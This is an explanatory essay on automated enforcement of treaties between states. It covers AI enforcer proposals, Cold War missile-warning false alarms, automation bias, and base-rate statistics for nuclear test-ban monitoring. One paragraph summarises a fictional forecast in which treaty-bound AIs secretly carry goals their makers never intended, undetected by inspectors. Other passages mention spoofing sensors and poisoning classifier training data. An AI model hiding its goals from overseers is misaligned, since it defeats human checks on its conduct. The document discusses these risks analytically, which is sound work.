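# False alarms, spoofed evidence and errors in automated treaty enforcement

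## What automated treaty enforcement is and where it can go wrong

In automated treaty enforcement, a computer system, called an *automated enforcer*, judges from monitoring data whether a state has broken a treaty and triggers the agreed penalty without a fresh human decision. No known treaty has an automated enforcer, though states already collect treaty data automatically. A few researchers have proposed giving AI systems the power to enforce agreements between rival states, and in September 2025 the US president promised an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

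Automated treaty enforcement is appealing because no government could block or delay a penalty once the conditions for it had been met. It is dangerous for the same reason, because the system could act before anyone had looked at the evidence and punish a state for something that never happened. Nobody has used automated enforcement between states, so most of the evidence on how it might err comes from missile warning, arms control monitoring, international law, machine learning research and automated penalties within countries.

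### Who enforces a treaty today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a convenient example because its central rule is simple. No party may carry out a nuclear explosion. States adopted the treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but its sensors have been running for years.

*Monitoring* means collecting data on what states do. For the test ban, seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound detectors and air samplers collect the data, and an organisation in Vienna gathers it. *Verification* means judging whether a state's conduct complies. The staff in Vienna supply data and analysis, but under the treaty only governments judge whether a state has tested a bomb. Once the treaty is in force, a suspicious government will be able to request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council must approve.

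The Council and the conference of all the parties then formally judge whether a state has complied. *Enforcement* is the action taken on that judgement. The conference can suspend a state's rights under the treaty or recommend joint measures against it, and the case can go to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that every UN member must apply.

Nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, divide the work in much the same way. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency gather and assess the evidence, the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a state has failed to comply, and the UN Security Council decides on penalties. In Iran's case, the Board found non-compliance in September 2005 and the Council first imposed sanctions fifteen months later, in December 2006. Diplomats voted at each stage. Such votes are slow and political,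 and a permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions, but the process gives the accused state time to respond and its accusers time to find any mistakes.

An automated enforcer would take over judging compliance and imposing penalties. Governments would decide in advance which sensors count, what the penalty is, and where to set the *decision threshold*, the probability of a violation at which the enforcer acts. The enforcer could then impose the penalty without anyone's further agreement. The penalty might be an automatic tariff, the loss of a deposit or, in the most ambitious proposals, armed force.

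### Proposals for treaty-enforcing AI

One such proposal appears in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which examines how long an institution could last if artificial general intelligence (AGI) ran it. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and one of its example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

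An enforced treaty could solve what political scientists call a commitment problem. Two rivals may fight even though both would prefer a compromise, because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain once the balance of power shifts. In a proposal they call speculative, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the rivals could jointly design AI systems whose goals represent the interests of both, then give those systems the means, including military means, to enforce the compromise later.

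Much of Finnveden and colleagues' argument concerns whether the AI would keep its original goals. They propose storing the goals with digital error correction, so that copying never corrupts them. For a high-stakes decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the AI that has not drifted, or poll many copies with slightly different backgrounds and take the majority verdict. These are reasonable protections against changing goals, but they do much less when the AI has the right goals and the wrong facts. A thousand copies that all receive the same forged satellite image will probably agree. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest briefing copies in different ways before they judge. This comes closer to addressing the problem, but it would catch a forgery only if the briefings drew on separate sources of data.

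In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast of AI development, two powers jointly design a superintelligence that is bound to obey an agreed treaty, then replace their existing AI systems with it. The forecast treats the binding as impossible today but easy once researchers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend. The replacement is harder, because each side has to check that the other is carrying it out. If one side defects when the changeover is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-bound AI, along with all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide datacentres full of the old systems. But once most of a country's machines run the new AI, they would find and expose the hidden datacentres, so cheating becomes very risky and neither side needs to trust the other.

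That reasoning considers only guilty states, not the case in which the treaty-bound AI reports a hidden datacentre that doesn't exist. By then, the accused government would have few machines left that its accuser did not control. The story's central failure is different. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, and in 2029 the United States replaces its chips under international monitoring. The deal is a sham, because both parent AIs had goals that their makers never intended, and Consensus-1 inherits them. A story is not evidence that this would happen, but it does show how inspectors could watch every chip being installed and still miss the AI's unintended goals.

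Automated treaty enforcement is different from treaty-following AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that carry out the instructions of the state they work for except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent restrains its own government and doesn't punish anyone else. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*, argues for such agents on the grounds that other nations have less reason to believe a nation's promises if its AI agents are willing to break the law. A treaty-following agent that misreads the facts may refuse a lawful order, but this harms the state that deployed it, which can investigate and fix the fault, whereas an automated enforcer's mistake harms another state.

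Recent draft treaties on AI itself are more cautious about automation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping access to current applications. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes a dispute resolution process whose stated purpose is to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", its name for the drastic steps that parties may take against dangerous AI work. So its drafters expected some accusations to be wrong and put a procedure between accusation and action. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would rely on auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies, and argue that a deal between the United States and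 China could be verified without futuristic technology.

### The enforcement chain

A collapsing mine can shake the ground much as a small nuclear test would. A detector's report of a possible violation is an *alert*, and an alert set off by the collapse is a *false alarm* because there was no nuclear test. If an analyst reviews the alert and dismisses it, no harm follows. If the enforcer instead concludes that the state tested a bomb, that conclusion is a *finding*, and it is a *false positive* because no violation occurred. A *false negative* is a missed violation, such as when a state muffles a small test in a large underground cavity and the enforcer finds nothing. With the same sensors and software, lowering the decision threshold catches more violators but also punishes more innocent states, while raising it does the reverse.

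Between the shaking ground and the penalty there are several places to go wrong. The table follows a test-ban case through all of them.

| Step | In the test-ban example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The ground shakes | Someone stages the event so that another state looks guilty |
| Sensor | Seismometers pick up the waves | The instrument is faulty, or someone feeds it a false signal |
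| Record | Stations store and transmit the data | Data go missing, or someone fabricates or alters them |
| Classifier | Software sorts explosions from earthquakes | It mistakes a harmless event for a test, perhaps because someone has tampered with its input or its training data |
| Attribution | The enforcer decides which state is responsible | It picks the wrong state |
| Finding | The enforcer compares the probability of a violation with its threshold | The threshold is too low, or the probability is badly off |
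| Penalty | The tariff rises or the deposit is lost | The harm is out of proportion, or nobody can undo it |
| Correction | The state appeals and seeks compensation | The remedy comes too late, or there is none |

Honest errors are unintended and can enter at any stage from the sensor onwards. An instrument may drift out of calibration, the classifier may mislabel an earthquake unlike any in its training data, or sunlight reflected off clouds may register as a missile launch, as it did on a Soviet warning satellite in 1983. Because these errors recur, engineers can count them in past data and estimate how often they will happen again. A second sensor that works on a different principle will often expose them.

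The rate of fabricated evidence is harder to estimate, because it appears when somebody stands to gain from it. A detector may receive none for ten years, then receive some in the first week that a penalty depends on its output. *Spoofing* feeds a false signal to a working sensor, which records it accurately, while *forgery* alters a real measurement or invents one. The distinction matters for defence because a digital signature can show that nobody has changed a record since the sensor made it, but not that the signal was genuine. An attacker may also target the classifier, by altering an input so that the model misclassifies it or by corrupting the model's training data.

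An automated system can also detect a real event and blame the wrong party. If a nuclear bomb explodes in the open ocean, every sensor may work, every record may be authentic and the classifier may correctly identify the explosion as nuclear, but this doesn't establish whose bomb it was. More seismometers would locate the explosion more precisely without identifying who was responsible. The mistake may be innocent, or someone may have arranged it. A *false flag* is a real act carried out so that another party takes the blame, and a better monitoring network will confirm more convincingly that the act took place.

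Today, people can stop a mistake at almost any stage of the enforcement process. An analyst can reject an alert, and a council can decline to vote. Full automation moves most of that checking to the stage in the final row of the table, after the penalty has been imposed.

### How near practice is

Automation today covers the early steps of treaty enforcement, but not the decision that a state has broken a treaty. In test-ban monitoring, software compiles a first bulletin of events from incoming signals, which analysts then review. In nuclear safeguards, some cameras and electronic seals send their data to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so inspectors do not have to collect it on site. IAEA staff still evaluate the data, and the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a state has complied.

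The boldest official promise so far concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), which Emma Ohlson of Pace University delivered to a UN committee, noted that the Convention still has no formal verification mechanism half a century after it took effect. The United States refused to support a draft verification protocol in 2001, and talks have made little progress since. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts think true verification may be impossible because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. A sensor can therefore work perfectly and still record the same thing whether the state is innocent or guilty.

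On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (*Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2025). The closest reading of the passage is The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran observer of the Convention's meetings. It notes that the topic took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no fact sheet or briefing paper came with it.

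The plan grew vaguer as officials elaborated on it. In an October statement, the United States spoke of "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. At an event in Geneva on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI could help states fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, improve investigations and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, according to The Trench, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". The American flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a discussion topic. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that AI verification worked and maintain confidence in it, the speakers avoided the questions.

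Observers disagree about how significant this is. CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that covers the Convention's meetings, noted that many aspects were unresolved but took DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level political attention. Fluegel thinks AI will not close the verification gap on its own, but that other governments should still treat the speech as a political opening, particularly since Russia had called the proposal "brilliant". The Trench doubts that the president had a concrete system in mind. Later events fit that doubt better. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that when the Convention's working group met again on 17 August 2026, the only working paper before it came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful laboratories. On the first day, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text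 on verification.

That session closed with a brief procedural report, and the draft of the group's main report was still being revised in the last week of August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group has one more session, on 7–11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. The draft a year earlier included the idea of a further working group to develop verification measures and consider whether any should be binding. Neither the speech nor the statements that followed it described an automatic penalty.

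## False alarms in missile warning and how they were caught

Missile warning systems have the longest record of reporting grave acts that never happened. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both used satellites, radars and computers to detect a nuclear attack, and both countries' systems raised false alarms. In every known case, somebody recognised the error before anyone launched a weapon. An automated enforcer would have no such person between the alert and the penalty, so it matters how the officers could tell that the alarms were false.

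*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes how the American system worked. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and a few minutes later ground radars tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup site and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers.

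When the data looked doubtful, duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference* to decide whether there was a threat. If they thought there might be one, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior officers and started precautions. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

### Test data on a live screen, November 1979

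On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching in a mass Soviet attack. The missiles were part of a test scenario that had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not tell this at first and began the procedures for a real attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

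SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. In less than a minute, their officers noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a report forwarded with Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found none of the 200 missiles. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

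Finding the cause took much longer. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive describes test software whose output moved to the live display for unexplained reasons. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the tests had not reproduced the exact failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

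### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

The first false display cleared, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first display, and that the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 six minutes after that. A later display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

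Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Everyone concluded within minutes that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that staff at all the posts knew there was no threat. Calling the conference triggered the precautionary takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, even though NORAD had by then confirmed that no attack was under way. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

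The fault was in a 46-cent chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip, which was in a device that prepared these messages, began replacing zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens showed no attack because they got their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

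The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, when the backup site's screen showed 9,000 missiles. It returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in its earlier configuration to find the cause. Engineers had installed a software change to catch the error, but it did not catch it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Of these cases, SAC's response on 3 June came closest to an automatic penalty. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on *any* indication of a missile attack, whether or not anyone believed it. After the incidents, SAC told him to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors under most conditions. NORAD reformatted the line checks so that a test message no longer looked like a warning with the numbers left blank, and installed a display of its outgoing messages.

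### Sunlight on cloud, September 1983

Both American false alarms arose in equipment downstream of the sensors, which had worked correctly. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the sensor itself. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, it came from a newly operational satellite system that detected launches by a different method from the American one.

The Soviet satellites followed long, elliptical orbits that took them far above the northern hemisphere. From there they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile's hot exhaust would stand out against black space and reflections from the ground would stay out of view. But that night, a few days after the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field lined up so that high cloud reflected sunlight into the satellite's detector.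 The computer reported one launch, then four more.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the control bunker near Moscow. An American missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and his superiors needed whatever was left of that time. Petrov reported a false alarm within minutes. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the operators watching the satellite's images could not see a missile. Ground radar, the best check, showed nothing either, but missiles launched from the United States would not yet have risen above its horizon when Petrov had to decide. He later admitted that he had not been certain.

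Historians disagree about how close this alarm came to causing a war. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who has written a history of the Soviet warning system, argues that Soviet commanders would have waited for stronger evidence than satellite data before launching. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied both countries' nuclear command systems, thought it was the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war. The alarm came three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, and Blair thought that leaders who expected an attack might have believed a report of one. Podvig's view fits the system's design better, since the radars existed to confirm satellite warnings. But nobody knows how frightened leaders would have applied that procedure with a few minutes left.

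### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected and correctly tracked it. The rocket was larger than those the site usually launched, and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. One such missile, exploding at high altitude, could have blinded Russia's radars ahead of a larger attack.

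The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian officers had perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond. They tracked the rocket until they could tell it was heading away from Russia, and their satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. Podvig has questioned whether the alert was as serious as popular accounts suggest, and no evidence has emerged that Russia prepared to fire.

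Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message, which would have prevented the alarm, never reached the radar crews. A treaty enforcer could make the same mistake with a declared mining blast or a notified vaccine trial if it kept declarations and sensor data in separate databases.

### How often officers had to judge

These incidents became famous because they escalated unusually far. NORAD's officers dismissed many more alerts that hardly anyone heard about. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's own counts.

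| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats, six of which led to a threat assessment conference. By 1983 they were evaluating about five possible threats a week. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it does not mean that the system was getting worse.

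Hart and Goldwater's account of the six individual threat assessment conferences doesn't support Marsh's description of them all as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch. On 3 October 1979, part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit registered on radar as a missile launch. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the early track of one left open the possibility that it would land in the United States.

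Sources count false alarms differently. GAO lists 6 June 1980 as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that officers kept the alarm below that level. Marsh states that there were no false alarms after 1980, using a definition that excludes any error officers resolved before a threat assessment conference. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued. The designers of an automated enforcer would also have to choose which errors to include in its reported error rate, and a count of wrongful penalties alone would omit the cases in which it nearly imposed one.

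### What exposed the errors

The most useful check was a second sensor that worked on a different physical principle, an approach American officers called *dual phenomenology*. Sunlight on cloud can trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but radar does not detect it. A second satellite of the same design, with a similar viewing angle, might have reported the same five missiles. Marsh calculated that if the president waited for both kinds of sensor to detect an attack, false alarms convincing enough to act on would be expected once in more than 19,000 years instead of once a year. This assumes that the two kinds of sensor fail independently.

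The two sources also have to stay separate until someone compares them. In 1979 and 1980 the radars and satellites were working, but faults further along the warning system made screens show missiles that did not exist. Officers caught the errors because they could compare the sensors' own output with NORAD's processed version. An automated enforcer that received only a combined score from a single processing centre could not make that comparison.

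Officers also asked whether the reported event made sense. Petrov doubted that a war would start with only five missiles, based on his knowledge of nuclear strategy rather than the satellite data. In June 1980 a screen showed that 220 missiles had hit the United States, but there had been no explosions. This kind of judgement could lead officers to dismiss a real attack, because an enemy can do something implausible. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who dealt so well with stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed it. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one.

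Both checks take time. Marsh estimated that an intercontinental missile would take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and that a second kind of sensor would confirm it between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. That could leave the president about 20 minutes to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine might take only 9 to 12 minutes, which would leave the president two and a half minutes if confirmation came quickly and no time if it came slowly.

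During the radar error of October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. He later said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### When the human check fails

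American officials took these incidents as proof that human judgement was a sufficient safeguard. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that short missile flight times made a "semi-automated" warning system necessary. He said the system would sometimes mislead, but that people would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war.

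GAO, however, said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have escalated much further during a crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. In 1979 and 1980 the officers had good evidence against the alarm and no particular reason to expect an attack. The outcome shows that a human check can work under those conditions, which is a weaker claim than Brown's.

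Patriot air defence crews worked in much worse conditions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed and that the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

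A human made the decision to fire on the Tornado, but this added very little protection. The crew had no second sensor or knowledge of friendly flights to check the computer against, and they had almost no time.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. All participants had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for those without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions while their gauges showed the opposite. The participants were students, so the exact figures may not apply to trained officers, but the Patriot inquiries describe similar behaviour.

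Experience with AI seems to help, though unevenly. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. Those who knew the least about AI tended slightly to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much, a bias that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An official with brief training on a treaty-monitoring system could therefore be a poor check on it.

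Current policy on AI in nuclear forces focuses on the final decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act signed that December says AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia were among the states that voted against it.

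Requiring a human to decide does little if an AI has already chosen which signals that human sees. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by requiring a human "in the loop" for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it. Hart and Goldwater also suggested separating the commander who judges whether an attack is under way from the one who responds. They admitted that little formal study supported the idea, but found nobody who disagreed with it. An automated enforcer would, by design, do both the judging and the responding.

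### Days instead of minutes

Treaty enforcement usually allows more time to check an alarm than missile warning does. If a state has secretly tested a bomb or built a forbidden laboratory, its accusers rarely lose anything by waiting a few days before they impose a tariff. In that time they can get data from a second sensor, hear the accused state's answer, and search for a notice like the one Norway sent. An enforcer that acts as soon as the probability of a violation crosses its threshold gives up this time for no military reason. Penalties meant to stop something already in progress, such as the training of a prohibited AI system, may allow less delay.

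A false report of a missile attack is exposed within half an hour, when no missiles arrive, so an officer who can wait that long will learn the truth. A false report of a hidden weapons laboratory can last for years, because the accusers would also expect a search to find nothing if the laboratory were well hidden. The accused state may be unable to explain the error, too. NORAD owned the computers that failed in 1979 and had four months to test them, but still could not reproduce the fault. An accused state might have no access to the equipment that produced the report. If the treaty required the state to prove why the evidence was wrong, the state could lose a case even though the sensors plainly disagreed.

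## Base rates and false positive rates in monitoring networks

NORAD's officers spent years examining possible missile attacks on the United States, none of which was real. Better sensors would have produced fewer alerts, but every alert would still have been false because there were no attacks. Similarly, when few states violate a treaty, most alerts are false even if the detector makes very few mistakes, so an enforcer that acted on every alert would mostly punish innocent states.

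### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Suppose a network checks 10,000 events a year in one state, such as earth tremors, chemical shipments or computing jobs. The *base rate* of violations is one in 100,000, so the state commits one about every ten years. The detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent events.

Over a century the network checks a million events, ten of which are violations. The detector catches an average of 9.9 of the ten, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 innocent events, or ten a year. So only about ten of the 1,010 alerts are true, which makes the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true, just under 1%.

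Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of violations that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent events that it wrongly flags. True alerts then make up *b* × *d* of all events, and false alerts make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives:

positive predictive value = (*b* × *d*) ÷ [(*b* × *d*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

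In the example this is 0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.00099999), or 0.98%.

An accused state can have a 99% chance of being innocent even when the monitoring network's false positive rate is 0.1%, because that rate applies to a very large number of innocent events. The rate is easily misread as the chance that the accused state is innocent.

The rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds of a violation after an alert are the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the alert is if a violation occurred than if it did not. Here the ratio is 99% ÷ 0.1%, or 990. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 101, so a violation is still unlikely even though the alert is strong evidence.

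Nobody knows the base rate of secret violations. If it were ten times higher, the predictive value would be 9% instead of 1%. The base rate also falls if the treaty's penalties deter violations. The detector then has fewer real violations to find but flags just as many innocent events, so a larger share of its alerts is false.

### Second checks and shared errors

Suppose a second check examines each alert, confirming 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirming 1% of the false alerts. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 8.9 true alerts and ten false ones remain per century, and the predictive value rises to 47%.

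The second check is more error-prone than the first detector, but it helps a great deal because it examines only about ten alerts a year. An enforcer that acted on the result would still wrongly punish the state about once a decade, or five times a year across fifty such states. A third independent check as good as the second would raise the predictive value to about 99%, but the three together would catch only 80% of violations.

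These figures assume the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the second check repeats half of the first detector's false alerts, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated list of mines. Of the 1,000 false alerts, 500 pass automatically and about five more pass by chance. The predictive value is then 1.7%, little better than with no second check.

| Share of the first detector's false alerts that the second check repeats | False alerts left per century | Predictive value after both |
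|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 20 | 31% |
| 10% | 109 | 8% |
| 50% | 505 | 1.7% |

Testing the second check on its own would hardly reveal the problem. It repeats the first detector's false alerts for only one in 2,000 innocent events, so its overall false positive rate would still be close to 1%. The testers would have to try it on innocent events that the first detector had flagged.

If a network runs both detectors on every event and requires them to agree, it catches 89% of violations and raises one false alert a decade. If an alert from either detector is enough, it catches 99.9% but raises about 110 false alerts a year. The looser rule makes sense for deciding what an analyst should look at. The stricter rule makes more sense for deciding whom to punish, although a violator can evade it by hiding from only one detector.

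Majority voting is a compromise between acting on any single detector's alarm and requiring all detectors to agree. If three independent detectors each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of innocent events, a majority vote catches about 97% of violations and wrongly flags about 0.03% of innocent events. The improvement is smaller if the detectors tend to make the same errors.

### How the test-ban network builds its event lists

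The base rate in the example is close to the real one for nuclear tests. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, counts 469,339 events in the test-ban network's reviewed bulletin from 2012 to 2024. North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, announced four nuclear tests in those years, or about one per 117,000 events. This excludes a disputed event near Lop Nur in China in 2020.

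At each station, software compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio jumps. A program called Global Association then looks for detections at different stations that a single event could have caused, given how long the waves take to travel. It issues a first list of events after about an hour and improved lists after about four and six hours. Analysts review the last list, correct the timings, delete events the software assembled from unrelated signals, and add events it missed.

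*Preliminary Analysis of the International Data Centre Pipeline* (Gauthier, 2009) covers 26 days of data from October 2002. The Centre's software assembled 3,758 events from 264,676 detections. Analysts rejected 2,052 of those events (55%) and added 240 that the software had missed. Gauthier cautions that many of the rejected events may have been real but failed the formal criteria for the Centre's bulletin, such as detection by at least three primary stations.

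When two real events happened close together, the software sometimes mixed their signals, missed one of the events and created a false one. In an automated enforcement system, the same error could both hide a violation and produce a false accusation.

Newer software has mainly reduced the number of missed events. NET-VISA, a machine learning program, uses the analysts' past bulletins to estimate how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance. It then searches for the set of events that best explains the detections. Between July 2018 and July 2019 it found 86% of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association, the older program. But 53% of the events it proposed had no match in the bulletin, compared with 56% for Global Association.

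Analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 to suggest events missing from the standard list. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues found in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that the number of events analysts saved then rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day. Analysts still have to search for events missing from the standard list. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, attribute about 17% of the final bulletin to this searching. Most of the added events are below magnitude 4, where a small or muffled test might fall.

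The discard rate also depends on what the bulletin accepts. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) found that 26% of the events analysts saved in 2022 did not meet the bulletin's criteria, up from 4% in 2002. The share grew as more stations contributed. An enforcer that used more sensors would likewise need a rule for marginal events.

When NET-VISA's developers chose how much past data it should learn from, they weighted a false event one-tenth as heavily as a missed one. That weighting is reasonable when an analyst can delete the false event, but not when the event triggers a penalty.

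The program also has a built-in base rate that treats an event as more probable where earthquakes are common, which could make a bomb test in a quiet region harder to detect. The developers therefore gave every location some probability of an event. For North Korea's 2013 test, the evidence from the stations far outweighed the penalty for an unusual location, but a much smaller test would produce weaker evidence.

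### Events that nobody can rule out

The reviewed bulletin includes natural events as well as possible explosions, so another program then screens out those that are clearly natural. For example, an earthquake may be too deep for anyone to have drilled a test shaft there, or its surface waves may be too strong, compared with its waves through the Earth's interior, to have come from an explosion. For events at sea, the program can also use underwater sound.

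According to Villagrán and colleagues, screening typically rules out about 32% of events. Another 35% are below magnitude 3.5, which the program does not consider, and 19% lack enough data. The remaining 14% have enough data, but the tests do not show that they are natural.

In 2024 that last group contained about 5,000 events, none of them a known nuclear test. Over 2012–2024 it contained roughly 65,000. Even if all four North Korean tests from those years were among them, only about one event in 16,000 was a nuclear explosion. An enforcer that treated every event not shown to be natural as a probable nuclear explosion would make about fourteen accusations a day.

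Stricter screening would leave fewer events to explain but could dismiss a real test. The program calculates another measure, which compares two kinds of wave at nearby stations, but does not use it because it could screen out an explosion. National governments and other users also seem to prefer the longer reviewed bulletin, which has 117 subscriptions, while the screened version has 15.

### Radioxenon and medical isotopes

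Seismometers cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, but the two can be told apart by detecting radioactive xenon, which nuclear fission produces. Xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can leak out through cracked rock. The network's air samplers are used to detect four radioactive isotopes of xenon, including xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days.

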